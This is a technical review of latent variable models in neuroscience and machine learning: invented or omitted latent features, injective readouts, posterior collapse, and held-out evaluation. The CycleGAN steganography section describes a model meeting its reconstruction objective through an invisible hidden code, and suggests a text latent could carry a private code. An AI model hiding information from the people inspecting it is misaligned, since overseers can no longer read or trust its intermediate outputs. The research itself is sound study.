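Sedler and colleagues simulated ten neurons driven by the Arneodo system, a mildly chaotic system with three variables. Log firing rates depended linearly on the true latent state, and both models, a GRU and a neural ODE, had readouts of that form, so a rigid readout could not explain any failure. The GRU needed ten latent variables to fit the data as well as a neural ODE with three. State R², the share of variation in a model's latents that the true state explains, reached 0.94 for the three-variable neural ODE. The GRU's peaked at 0.69, with 50 latent variables, which left about 30% of the variation unexplained by the true state.

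Some of the surplus appeared in plots of the latent as long trails leading into the main pattern. Sedler and colleagues examined each model's fixed points, the states that its update rule leaves unchanged. Near these points, the large GRUs had many extra directions along which activity decays, so the encoder could start the latent far from the states that the true system visits and let the error die away. In a model of real recordings, a researcher might mistake such a trail for a process by which the circuit prepares to act.

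The State R² of Neural ODEs also declined gradually with more than three latent variables. On two of the three main test systems, the improvement in fit levelled off at three variables, which would have helped a researcher choose the right number. On the more chaotic Lorenz system, models with five and ten variables fit substantially better than models with three, so a researcher choosing by fit would have chosen too many.

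Sedler and colleagues suspect that extra variables help correct errors in the starting state, which grow quickly in a chaotic system. The Lorenz system has a maximum Lyapunov exponent of 1.091, so a tiny error roughly triples in one unit of time. The least chaotic of the three systems has an exponent of 0.076, so the error grows by about 8% in the same time. The explanation fits these results, but three systems are too few to establish it.

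### An injective readout on simulated neurons

In 2023 Versteeg and colleagues kept the neural ODE and changed the readout. Their model, ODIN (Ordinary Differential equations autoencoder with Injective Nonlinear readout), first pads the latent with zeros until it has one number per neuron. With three latent variables and twelve neurons, it adds nine zeros. A network then calculates a small correction to all twelve numbers and adds it. The model repeats this step 20 times, and the final numbers are the log firing rates. If every correction changes slowly enough as its input changes, different latents always give different firing rates, so the readout is injective. Subtracting the corrections in reverse order approximately recovers the latent.

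The data again came from the Arneodo system. If we call its variables a, b and c, they change at the rates

a′ = b, b′ = c, c′ = 5.5a − 4.5b − c − a³.

The system has three fixed points, at a = 0 and a = ±2.35, with b = c = 0. This time each neuron's firing rate was an S-shaped function of a mixture of the three variables. The functions ranged from nearly straight to almost a step, so the rates lay on a curved surface that a linear readout could not reproduce. Versteeg and colleagues trained 75 models, using five random seeds for each combination of three readout types and five latent sizes.

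| Readout | Nonlinear | Designed to be injective | Mean State R² with three latent variables | With more than three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | No | 0.70 | Never reached the three-variable scores of the other readouts |
| MLP | Yes | No | 0.89 | Fell rapidly |
| ODIN | Yes | Yes | 0.93 | Stayed high |

The linear readout also needed many more latent variables to reach its best fit, as expected from the parabola example. Its State R² was 0.70, well below the 0.94 that a neural ODE with a linear readout achieved in 2022, when the simulated rates suited such a readout. The two studies used different generators and training settings, so curvature may not explain the whole difference. The three-variable linear models captured all three fixed points but not the rotation around the central one, so a researcher relying on them would have misdescribed how the system behaves there.

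With three latent variables, the MLP did nearly as well as ODIN. Injectivity made a large difference only when the model had more latent variables than it needed. Models fitted to recordings usually do, because the true number is unknown and a cautious modeller will allow too many rather than too few.

To study unread activity on its own, Versteeg and colleagues returned to data that suited a linear readout. Three latent variables were enough in principle, yet models with more than three fit better. The effective rank of the best-fitting models never exceeded 4, and it averaged 3.74 in models with ten latent variables. They conclude that around six of the ten had no effect on the predicted log rates. That number is approximate because effective rank only partly counts weak directions, but it supports their account, in which variables that barely reach the output could still help the generator.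 Another possible explanation is that a larger latent is easier to train. Holding the unread variables fixed and checking whether later predictions get worse would help separate the two explanations.

The ten-variable ODIN models had higher cycle consistency than the ten-variable MLP models, and their cycle consistency was more robust to noise. Versteeg and colleagues also trained models with different readout sizes and different penalties on large weights. Some of the MLP models had a good fit but a poor latent, while none of the ODIN models did. Stronger penalties tended to make the MLP models' latents worse, so ordinary regularization did not substitute for injectivity in this case.

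To test whether ODIN's advantage came from some other property of its readout, Versteeg and colleagues replaced the readout with an invertible neural network, which is also injective but has a different architecture. Its fit and State R² were similar to ODIN's, and State R² also stayed stable above three latent variables. This is good evidence that injectivity matters, but the comparison with the MLP model does not fully isolate its effect. ODIN also runs its readout backwards inside the encoder to set the starting latent, and the MLP model has no equivalent step. The main results also come from a single simulated system.

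### Recordings from a monkey

Versteeg and colleagues then modelled recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of a monkey reaching for targets on a screen while avoiding obstacles. The true latent was unknown, so their main measure of interpretability was the number of latent variables needed for a good fit. They scored the fit in bits per spike on neurons withheld from the encoder.

With ten latent variables, ODIN scored 0.333, AutoLFADS (a recurrent model with automatic tuning) scored 0.237, and Gaussian process factor analysis (an older method that infers smoothly changing factors) scored 0.204. A neural ODE with a linear readout scored 0.287 even with 25 latent variables.

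These scores support the use of a nonlinear readout, but they are weak evidence for an injective one, since the MLP model performed about as well as ODIN. In the simulations, the two had differed mainly in State R², which cannot be calculated for a monkey. Versteeg and colleagues also plotted the latents, but found no obvious visual differences between ODIN's and the linear model's, despite the gap in their scores.

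AutoLFADS with 100 latent variables scored higher than ODIN with ten. Versteeg and colleagues respond that better reconstruction often comes with a less accurate latent, as it did in their simulations. That may be true here, but motor cortex may also have more than ten dimensions of real dynamics, and the recordings are not enough to distinguish these possibilities. Someone who wants a compact description can reasonably prefer the ten-variable model, but that does not establish that the description is correct.

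### What an injective readout leaves open

ODIN's readout is only approximately injective. Guaranteeing injectivity requires a limit on how sharply the corrections can change, which Versteeg and colleagues did not enforce. Instead, they checked the trained readouts by running them forwards and then backwards. The recovered latents matched the originals with an R² of 0.997 for three variables and 0.988 for ten, so the approximation was a minor concern in these models. Restricting the network's weights can provide a strict guarantee.

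Even exact injectivity does not rule out invented features. Return to the sequence of squares, and suppose that two neurons both produce the output 1, 4, 9, 16. Let the readout for the first neuron be z₁, and for the second

z₁ + z₂ − 2√z₁ − 1.

This readout is injective for positive z₁, because we can calculate z₁ from the first output and then z₂ from the second. But along the model's path, z₂ always equals 2√z₁ + 1, so the last three terms cancel, both neurons receive the correct value, and the false two-dimensional mechanism fits perfectly. A flexible injective readout can therefore let a model invent a latent feature that its output does not require, which an injective linear readout cannot do. This is harder than with a non-injective readout, because training would have to find a precise cancellation instead of just setting a weight to zero.

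Versteeg and colleagues are more cautious in their 2026 paper. They describe injectivity as necessary but not sufficient for excluding invented features, since a feature may change the predicted rates too little for spike data to reveal it. They also point out that a readout with no built-in constraint may still be injective on the data after training. They shift their emphasis from designing an injective readout to testing the trained one.

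Their main test for this is cycle consistency. They trained 35 neural ODE models, with between 2 and 64 latent variables, on simulated neurons from a network that stores three bits. Cycle consistency closely tracked State R², and both declined as the number of latent variables grew. This is encouraging because cycle consistency can be computed without knowing the true latent. However, the models received the network's true inputs, which an experimenter would rarely have.

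The result also depends on the method used to recover the latent. The 2026 version fits a linear readout and inverts it, while the 2023 version trains a nonlinear network. For the two-variable model of the squares with its original readout, a nonlinear network could calculate z₂ from the output y as 2√y + 1, and recovery would appear perfect. The linear version would detect the problem because inverting the readout gives no information about z₂. But the linear version can be misleading on curved data, so the toolkit that accompanies the 2026 paper includes both.

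A Princeton student thesis, *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), tested an earlier form of these measures on networks that perform a decision task. Measures of fit were reliable for all its models, but State R² and cycle consistency were reliable only for low-dimensional ones. This limits their usefulness for detecting invented features, which are mainly a problem in high-dimensional models. The thesis also found that fitted models could match the data without preserving the timescales of the true network.

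A fitted model may also misrepresent a circuit seriously when State R² falls only slightly. Versteeg and colleagues (2026) simulated a memory circuit that stores a stimulus in the timing of its oscillations relative to a reference rhythm. As they enlarged the latent of the fitted models, the match between predicted and true firing rates rose from an R² of 0.68 to 0.77, while State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The surplus features accounted for little of the latent's variation, but they separated the stimuli in a way that suggested the circuit stored them as different levels of activity rather than in the timing of its oscillations.

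### Inputs from outside the recorded circuit

ODIN treats the recorded neurons as a closed system, in which the current latent determines the next one. Real circuits constantly receive signals from the senses and from other brain areas. If a model leaves out these signals, its generator has to produce their effects. Versteeg and colleagues acknowledged the missing inputs as a main limitation in 2023, and warned that a non-injective model might invent a latent feature to account for an outside input.

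Inferring the inputs along with the latent creates a different difficulty. If a neuron stays active for a second after a brief flash, the circuit may be holding a memory of the flash, or another area may be sending a signal for the whole second. The recording could be the same in both cases.

In Versteeg and colleagues' 2026 experiments with the three-bit memory network, some models scored well on both fit and cycle consistency but inferred badly wrong inputs. In one, the latent was almost identical to the true one, yet the generator had none of the relevant fixed points, which are the states that hold the memory in the true network. Instead, the inferred inputs held the latent in place. This model had invented no latent features, but its description of the computation was still wrong. Versteeg and colleagues call this error dynamical misattribution and expect that researchers will need both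 perturbations and recordings from several brain areas to resolve it.

*Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (November 2026) presents a model with no explicit map from latent to neurons. The model recovered the path and the unstable fixed point of a simulated oscillator. It did better than SING, which models the neurons' activity explicitly, and better handled neurons whose firing depended on their own recent spikes. Without an explicit map, injectivity is no longer an issue in the same form, but the latent can still contain surplus structure. The paper aligned the inferred latent to the true one, the direction that does not penalize extra variables, so its latent scores do not test for invented features in the way that State R² does.

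### When extra dimensions are useful

*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) provides a case against always choosing the smallest latent that fits as a way to avoid invented features. Zang, Hao and Cai simulated the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell, in which three hidden variables, called gates, control the flow of current through the membrane. Their models received only current and voltage. Prediction error fell sharply up to three latent variables and only gradually after that. At three, the error was almost identical across five training runs. A researcher looking for the smallest adequate latent might well stop there.

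Zang and colleagues then fitted a decoder that estimated the true gates from the latent and the voltage. With three latent variables, its R² was 0.995 on familiar types of stimulation but only 0.378 on new types. On the new types, R² rose to 0.806 with five latent variables and 0.841 with six. The additional variables were not needed to describe the true state, but they made it much easier to recover under new conditions. These results do not rule out invented activity in the additional variables, because the decoder estimated the true gates from the inferred latent and could ignore any activity that did not help estimate them.

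Recovering the state did not guarantee recovering the right rule for how it changes either. In tests where the experimenter sets the voltage, a decoder using the latent and the voltage estimated the fastest gate with an R² above 0.99 at three, five and six latent variables, though the voltage alone gave 0.976. When Zang and colleagues used the decoder to translate the model's dynamics into changes in that gate, the result matched the true equations with an R² of only 0.271, 0.303 and 0.109, respectively.

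Researchers can also choose the size of the latent by comparing how quickly nearby states separate in the true network and in the fitted models. When Versteeg and colleagues made this comparison in the three-bit memory experiment, the closest matches had 8 to 16 latent variables. In that range, the fit had stopped improving and surplus structure was starting to appear. The comparison requires the true network, so researchers can use it in simulations but not when analyzing recordings.

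Versteeg and colleagues also mention a strategy that works on recordings, which is to train many models and either trust the features that recur or find the smallest size at which independent models agree. This would reveal an invented feature that depends on the random seed, but not one that the architecture encourages. The large GRUs that Sedler and colleagues examined developed extra decaying directions on all three of their main test systems. Several GRUs could therefore have agreed on a feature that none of the true systems had, so the comparison should include models with different kinds of generator and readout.

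## What can a latent omit or hide while reconstruction stays good?

A latent can leave out a feature of the true system. Omissions usually make reconstruction worse, but some barely affect the score, even when the missing feature matters most. A latent can also keep the information in a form that nobody can read.

### Small features and large variances

Suppose a 64 by 64 image shows a white ball, 3 pixels wide and 3 pixels high, on a black background. The ball covers 9 of the 4,096 pixels. If black is 0 and white is 1, a reconstruction without the ball has a mean squared error of 9/4,096, or about 0.0022. A reconstruction that includes the ball but gets the brightness of every pixel wrong by 0.047 has the same error, even though losing the ball is worse if the image comes from a ball game.

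How much omitting the ball lowers FVE depends on what else changes between images. If only the ball moves, it accounts for all the variance, and a model that omits it has an FVE of about 0. If the background and lighting also change, the ball's share of the variance may be tiny.

Squared error favours features with large variance, whether or not they are useful. Take two independent features with variances of 99 and 1, and a linear autoencoder with one latent variable. Its best choice is to keep the first feature, which gives an FVE of 0.99, even if the user needs the second. With more latent variables, a linear autoencoder keeps the directions of largest variance, as principal component analysis does. (A sparse autoencoder has a similar reason to miss rare features.)

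Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested how much this matters for recognizing objects. They took TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, and ordered the directions of pixel variation by their variance. They then removed some directions from every image and trained a classifier on the result. With only the top directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance, the classifier's test accuracy was 45%. With only the bottom directions, which held 20%, it was 55%. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two sets overlap.)

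An autoencoder with enough latent variables can keep both high-variance and low-variance directions, but Balestriero and LeCun found that it learns the low-variance ones exponentially more slowly. Reconstructions can therefore look good long before the latent contains the information needed for classification. This conflict between reconstruction and classification was mild for images without backgrounds and grew with realistic backgrounds, higher resolution and finer classes.

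They also trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten classes. The only difference within a pair was that one autoencoder had an extra loss for predicting the class from the latent. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The extra loss made the latent much better for classification without changing the reconstruction error, so a researcher could not have used that error to choose between the latents.

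### Changing what the model has to reconstruct

One remedy is to remove part of the input and train the model to fill it in, as a masked autoencoder (MAE) does with patches of an image. In a linear analysis, Balestriero and LeCun found that masking can shift the latent towards features that help classification, and they proved that adding Gaussian noise to the input cannot. But the best mask size varied between data sets, and some masks made the latent worse for simple images of digits. Choosing a mask therefore takes some knowledge of how people will use the latent.

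Another remedy is to stop reconstructing pixels. Joint-embedding methods create several versions of an image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and train the encoder to give them similar latents. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches mathematically for linear models. Reconstruction is safer when the irrelevant features are weak, because the useful ones then have the most variance, while joint embedding is safer when the irrelevant features are strong.

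Van Assel and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with deep networks. As they made image corruption more severe, the classification accuracy of an MAE fell by an average of 25.1%, compared with 10.5% and 12.4% for two joint-embedding methods, DINO and BYOL. However, joint-embedding methods need alterations that match the features the user wants to ignore, and more data cannot correct a poor match. For instance, an encoder trained to ignore colour would be bad at telling apart birds that differ only in colour.

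Pixel reconstruction has also improved since 2024. In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an enhanced MAE called Pixio on two billion web images. They masked larger areas, so the model could not fill a gap by copying neighboring patches, and they made the readout deeper. In the original MAE, the most useful features appeared around the 20th of the encoder's 32 blocks, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the later blocks were doing work that the shallow readout could not. Increasing the readout from 8 blocks to 32 raised accuracy on one ImageNet classification test from 35.3% to 55.8%.

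Pixio matched or beat DINOv3, a leading joint-embedding model, on most tests of depth estimation, 3D reconstruction, segmentation and robot control. On indoor depth estimation, for example, its error was 0.268 against DINOv3's 0.320. This is evidence against the general claim that reconstruction produces poor features. Pixio did worse at classifying ImageNet photographs from a frozen latent, although DINOv3 had the advantage of training on ImageNet images. Depth and layout affect many pixels, so a latent that reconstructs pixels well is likely to contain them, whereas the difference between two dog breeds may affect only a few.

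### The missing ball in 2026

The ball example resembles a real problem in world models, learned simulators that predict what an agent will observe after each action. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) describes a common failure in which the reconstruction loss ignores small objects. It introduces TWISTER, a model that is also trained to pick out the correct future image from a batch of alternatives. Doing this in the video game Pong requires details such as the ball's position.

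In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined TWISTER and four other world models whose agents had learned to play Pong. They froze each world model and let a separate, competent player act inside it. All five produced visible errors, including balls that vanished, reversed direction for no reason or passed through a paddle.

They then trained a new agent entirely inside each frozen world model and tested it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. With STORM, the original agent had scored 18.7, but the new one scored −21. With TWISTER, the score fell from 17.7 to −13.3, so the extra prediction task had not made its world model reliable.

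Lu and colleagues added a second reconstruction loss, averaged over only the ball's pixels. In the 64 by 64 example, leaving out the ball adds 0.0022 to the ordinary loss but 1 to the ball loss, before any weighting. In a controlled comparison, adding the ball loss raised the new players' scores by 6 to 12 points for four of the five models, which is good evidence that the ordinary loss had given the ball too little weight.

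STORM did not improve, because its main fault was that it responded poorly to the player's actions. Players trained in the other four models also still scored far below the maximum of 21, so the weighting of the ball explains only part of the problem. The remedy also requires someone to know in advance that the ball matters and to mark its pixels. It would not help with a rule of the game that has no location in the image.

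### When the readout does not need the latent

Yang and colleagues found that an oversized readout made Pixio's features worse, and they suggest that such a readout can take over the encoder's work. In a VAE, the readout can take over so completely that the latent contains no information about the input.

A VAE's encoder gives each input a distribution over latents that approximates the posterior, the distribution of the latent given the input. In posterior collapse, the posterior is the same as the prior for every input, so the latent carries no information about the data.

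A latent is especially likely to omit information while reconstruction stays good when the readout is powerful. For example, an autoregressive readout generates an image one pixel at a time, using the earlier pixels as well as the latent. Nearby pixels are so closely related that the readout can learn to produce realistic images from the earlier pixels alone.

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, explained why the usual training objective allows this. They split the objective into two costs, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

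- The distortion, D, is the average negative log-likelihood of the input given its latent. It is the reconstruction loss.
- The rate, R, is the average KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prior. It is an upper limit on how much information the latent carries about the input.

VAE training minimizes D + R. The negative of this sum is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data. If H is the entropy of the data and I is the information that the latent carries about the input, then

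H − D ≤ I ≤ R.

Suppose H is 80 nats. A perfect readout that ignores the latent has R = 0 and D = 80, so I must be 0. A latent that records each image exactly can have R = 80 and D = 0, so I must be 80. A third model could have R = 40 and D = 40. In all three, R + D is 80, so the ELBO is the same and the objective does not favor any of them.

Alemi and colleagues simulated data from a noisy two-valued latent that carried 0.5 nats of information about each observation. A VAE trained on the ELBO reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but its rate, an upper bound on the information its latent carries about each observation, was only 0.0002 nats. They then trained the same model to minimize reconstruction error while keeping the rate close to 0.5 nats. It reached a rate of 0.4999 nats and recovered the two groups in the true latent.

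They also trained models on the MNIST handwritten digits with the objective D + βR. A smaller β reduces the penalty for using the latent. The table shows results for one architecture with an autoregressive readout.

| β | R | D | D + R | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input: an 8 became a 3 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Kept the digit and stroke width but varied the details |
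| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Kept the digit and its style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly exact |

The first two models differ by only 0.3 nats in D + R, but the first has an empty latent and the second has a useful one. Comparing an input with its reconstruction would reveal the collapse, but looking only at the ELBO, or at new images generated by the model, would not. Even the distortion is only about 9% higher in the collapsed model, because the readout receives the correct earlier pixels when it predicts each new one. Knowing which of ten equally common digits an image shows can lower the distortion by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, out of about 80, so, as with the ball, the feature people care about most accounts for little of the score.

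Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting R and D separately, which takes no extra work. To fix the problem, they suggest lowering β or setting a target rate. Lowering β to 0.1 doubled D + R and made newly generated images much worse. Setting a target rate requires a reasonable guess at how much information the latent should carry. In the simulation, they took the target of 0.5 from the true process, which a researcher with real data could not do.

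### Collapse as a failure of identifiability

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that the exact posterior collapses if and only if the latent is non-identifiable. They call a latent non-identifiable if, in the fitted model, the data are equally probable whatever value the latent takes. This sense is narrower than the usual one, in which rotated Gaussian factors are also non-identifiable. Those factors have not collapsed, because changing them still changes the output.

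The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data given z. If that probability is the same for every z, the posterior equals the prior. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, that probability cannot depend on z.

Suppose the data form two clusters and a flexible model has a latent with two values. The model could fit the data with each value producing a different cluster, or with each value producing both clusters in the right proportions. Both fits give the data the same likelihood, but in the second the latent carries no information about which cluster a point belongs to. Better optimization would not rule out the second fit, because both are optimal.

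Wang and colleagues' remedy is an injective readout, which rules out the second fit. In a test on Yahoo text, an ordinary VAE used none of its latent variables, while the injective version used 80% of them. Their log-likelihoods were −519.7 and −519.5, so comparing fit would barely have revealed the difference. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the injective version raised the share of variables in use from 10% to 100% and also improved the fit.

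Training the readout takes a lot of computation because its output is the gradient of a neural network. The computation per training step can grow with the square of the number of parameters, while for an ordinary VAE it grows in proportion to that number. Injectivity rules out only exact collapse. In a simple linear model, Wang and colleagues raised the noise until the data carried almost no information about the latent, and the posterior became nearly identical to the prior. The remedy also does not make the whole model identifiable in the usual sense.

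Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, give a rule for when assumed noise makes the latent collapse. It applies to VAEs whose readout predicts each pixel's mean and assumes a fixed amount of Gaussian noise around it. The latent collapses when the assumed noise variance exceeds the data's variance in its most variable direction. In simulated data where that variance was 1, the rate fell to zero as the assumed noise variance reached 1. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST also supported the rule.

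In a linear VAE, the same comparison applies to each direction separately, so collapse depends on each feature's variance. Features with less variance than the assumed noise disappear from the latent, while stronger ones remain. Assuming less noise brings the weaker features back, but the latent may also start to record real noise. Halving the noise variance doubles the weight of squared error relative to the rate, which has much the same effect as halving β. The rule does not cover autoregressive readouts, where collapse first became a serious problem. Researchers are still proposing new remedies for VAEs, such as the variance equalization in *λ-VAE* (2026).

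### Information that nobody can see

A latent can also contain everything the readout needs and still mislead anyone who inspects it. A well-known example is CycleGAN, a model that translates between two kinds of image without matched examples. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, and another turned the map back into a photograph. They were trained to produce images that a further network would classify as real, and to recover each original photograph from its map. The map therefore served as the latent, with the first network as its encoder and the second as its readout.

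The designers hoped that requiring an accurate reconstruction would force the map to show what was in the photograph. Chu and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions included details that were not visible in the map. In one example, the map showed a white roof with black dots as plain grey, but the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. When they increased the local contrast of the map, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty.

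For example, let s be the brightness of a point on the roof, from 0 to 1. The encoder draws the point on the map with a grey value of 0.5 + 0.01s, which looks the same to a person for every s. The readout subtracts 0.5, multiplies by 100 and recovers s exactly. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would be just as hard to see on the map, but it would produce errors of around 1 in the reconstruction, the whole range from black to white.

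Chu and colleagues exposed the signal by adding noise to the map. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 did nearly the maximum damage to the reconstruction. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied gradually across the map did much less damage. The readout therefore relied mainly on the fine pattern and much less on the roads and buildings that a person would see.

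They also edited a tree into a photograph and recorded how the map changed. Adding the same change to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code could not be read as a fixed set of symbols. In another test, they could make the readout produce almost any photograph they chose by adding an imperceptible pattern to almost any map.

The objective makes such a code useful because many photographs correspond to the same map. Roof colours and tree positions do not appear on an ordinary map, so the networks must encode them some other way to reconstruct the photograph exactly. Training also adjusts both networks together. As training went on, Chu and colleagues could control the readout with smaller and smaller patterns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites the case as an example of a system that meets its objective in an unintended way. A latent made of text could contain a private code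 for the same reason.

*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) reports hidden signals in two other translation models. In one example, a CycleGAN turned a street scene into a map of labelled objects and labelled a car as building and tree, yet the reconstruction showed the original car. Hidden signals also appeared in translation between images of two actors performing the same actions, where each image had a single correct counterpart, so a mismatch in detail is not the only cause.

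The simplest remedy Bashkirova and colleagues tried was to add noise to the translated image before reconstructing the original, so that training could not rely on a faint signal. In the actor experiment, this reduced the model's sensitivity to noise from 6.5 to 1.1 and its translation error from 32.5 to 22.2. They also tried training an extra network to tell originals from reconstructions. This reduced the sensitivity to 2.4, but on street scenes the model still hid information about road markings. They detected the hidden information by changing every pixel of the label map to the nearest permitted colour before reconstruction, which removes faint signals but keeps the labels.

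Removing a hidden signal makes the reconstruction less exact, because some details have no visible place in the latent. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that turns a map with place names into a satellite image and back. The satellite image looks normal, but the model can restore the correct names only because the image contains a hidden signal. Wu and colleagues add noise to the satellite image and send unmatched content, such as the names, through a separate channel. This prevented the model from adding false place names when it turned real satellite images into maps. However, the method assumes that little of the content is unmatched, and the separate channel consists of learned features, so the user knows where the missing information went but cannot read it directly.

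## Does predicting held-out data show that the latent dynamics are right?

One could reply that these failures are a kind of overfitting, so researchers should score a model on data it was not given. Neuroscientists often hold out some trials (repeated runs of an experiment) and test the trained model on them.

A stricter test, called co-smoothing, also holds out neurons. During training, the model learns to predict all the recorded neurons, but its encoder receives spikes from only some of them, the held-in neurons. At test time, the encoder receives the held-in neurons' spikes from new trials, and the readout predicts the held-out neurons' firing. A model that only copied its input would fail. Researchers usually report the score in bits per spike.

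If two models differ only by an invertible change of the latent that the readout undoes, they make the same predictions, and held-out data cannot tell them apart. Held-out data could still rule out other wrong models if those score worse than the right one. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, cite 15 papers as examples of the common assumption that good held-out prediction guarantees that the latent matches the true one.

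### Many landscapes with the same score

Genkin and Engel (2020) tested this assumption in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, using a model simple enough to interpret directly. Its latent is a single number that moves like a ball on a hilly landscape, rolling downhill while random kicks push it around. A valley is an attractor, a state to which activity tends to return. One valley means the circuit fluctuates around a single state, and two mean it switches between states. The latent's value sets a neuron's firing rate, and the neuron fires spikes randomly at that rate.

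They simulated spikes from a known landscape and then fitted a new landscape by gradient descent, which changes the shape in small steps to make the spikes more probable. At some point during training, the fitted landscape closely matched the true one, but further training added false hills and valleys. The score on held-out data improved quickly at first and then hardly changed for a long stretch of training, during which both correct and incorrect landscapes predicted new spikes almost equally well.

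Researchers usually keep the model with the best held-out score. When Genkin and Engel repeated the simulation with new random spikes, the model selected this way sometimes had a landscape close to the true one and sometimes had one with false features. The held-out spikes are noisy too, so when many models have nearly the same score, which one scores best depends on chance. Common regularization methods did not solve the problem.

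More data would help here. The method reliably recovered the true landscape when it was trained on fresh spikes at every step, to imitate an unlimited recording. But it was also given the true relationship between latent and firing rate, which prevents the model from stretching or bending its latent.

Genkin and Engel's alternative is to keep the features that agree across separate samples of data:

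1. Split the data in two and fit a series of increasingly complex landscapes to each part.
2. Measure each landscape's complexity by how much structure it gives to the latent's path.
3. Compare landscapes of equal complexity from the two parts.
4. Keep the most complex landscapes that still agree.

Matching the complexity is necessary because the same feature can appear at different training steps in the two parts. In the simulations, landscapes from different samples overlapped closely up to about the true complexity, then diverged because each sample had its own noise.

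They applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where spiking alternates between strong and faint episodes. The landscapes with the best held-out scores differed between parts of the data. The landscapes chosen because they agreed across parts of the data had two valleys, and fits to different recording channels gave similar results. This supports the view that the activity switches between two states rather than fluctuating around one.

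Requiring agreement between samples cannot remove features that a model's design produces every time, and neither can requiring agreement between training runs. The method also needs a way to measure a fitted model's complexity, and Genkin and Engel noted that neural networks lacked a suitable one.

### Students with too many states

Dabholkar and Barak studied extraneous latent features with hidden Markov models (HMMs). An HMM moves between a few discrete states, and each state sets the probability that each neuron fires. They built a "teacher" HMM with four states that nearly always followed one another in a ring, and used it to simulate 2,000 training trials of ten time steps. They then trained 400 "student" HMMs, with 4 to 15 states, on the same data. The encoder received the activity of 20 neurons, and the co-smoothing score measured how well the student predicted the activity of another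 50.

All the students had high co-smoothing scores. Dabholkar and Barak trained one decoder to predict the teacher's state from each student's, and another to predict the student's state from the teacher's. The error in predicting the teacher's state varied little and closely followed the co-smoothing score. The error in predicting the student's state varied widely and had little relationship to the score. A high co-smoothing score therefore showed that a student's latents contained the true states, but did not rule out that they contained something else as well.

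A student with more states can match the teacher's dynamics better than one with fewer. One student had ten states but spent nearly all its time in a ring of four, like the teacher. Another had only eight states, and its main ring was also correct, but it often started outside the ring, on a branch that led into it, and sometimes left the ring again. Its extra states did not make its predictions worse because they gave the neurons the same firing probabilities as true states.

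### Fitting the readout from a few trials

Dabholkar and Barak's remedy is few-shot co-smoothing. They freeze the trained encoder and use only k trials to fit a new readout from the latent to an additional group of neurons. They then score the readout's predictions on test trials and average the scores over many random choices of the k trials.

Fitting the readout from few trials penalizes duplicate states because each state needs its own estimate of how the neurons fire. Suppose the true state does not change over two time steps, and a neuron fires with probability 0.5 at each. One student uses one state for both steps, while another uses a separate state for each. With six trials, the first student estimates the probability from 12 observations, with a standard error of 0.14. The second has only six observations for each state, so its standard error is 0.20 and its resulting loss in prediction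 is about twice as large. With 600 trials, the standard errors fall to 0.014 and 0.020, and the two students predict almost equally well.

The remedy worked well in the simulation. Dabholkar and Barak selected students whose co-smoothing scores were no more than 0.001 below the teacher's, and fitted new readouts to six trials. Students with higher few-shot scores had fewer extraneous features, as measured by how well the teacher's state predicted the student's. Making ordinary co-smoothing harder by giving the encoder only five neurons lowered the scores but did not identify the better students. The few-shot result also held for linear models with continuous latents.

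A separate analysis of linear regression added noise variables to a correct latent. The strength of these variables affected the prediction error when there were fewer training samples than latent variables, but not when there were more. The choice of k, the number of training samples, therefore matters.

### Comparing models on real recordings

Real recordings have no teacher model to compare against, so Dabholkar and Barak compared models with one another. They trained 200 LFADS models, which are recurrent autoencoders, and 120 STNDT models, which are transformers, on recordings from monkeys solving mazes. They kept the models with the best co-smoothing scores from each group. They then used linear regression to predict every model's latent from every other model's, which they call cross-decoding.

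If all these models contain the true latent and each adds extraneous features of its own, the model with the fewest additions should be the easiest to predict from the others. In the HMM simulation, this test, called cross-decoding, followed the true error even more closely than few-shot co-smoothing did. On the monkey recordings, models with better few-shot scores were easier to predict from the others, while ordinary co-smoothing scores showed no such relationship. The LFADS models that were easiest and hardest to predict had almost the same co-smoothing scores, 0.3647 and 0.3643.

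These results are good evidence that co-smoothing misses differences between latents, but weaker evidence that the preferred latents are correct. Cross-decoding cannot detect an extraneous feature that most of the models share. Dabholkar and Barak combined the two architectures, and models that were hard to predict from one were generally hard to predict from the other too. This makes it less likely that the results come from a quirk of a single architecture, but both architectures may still produce the same error.

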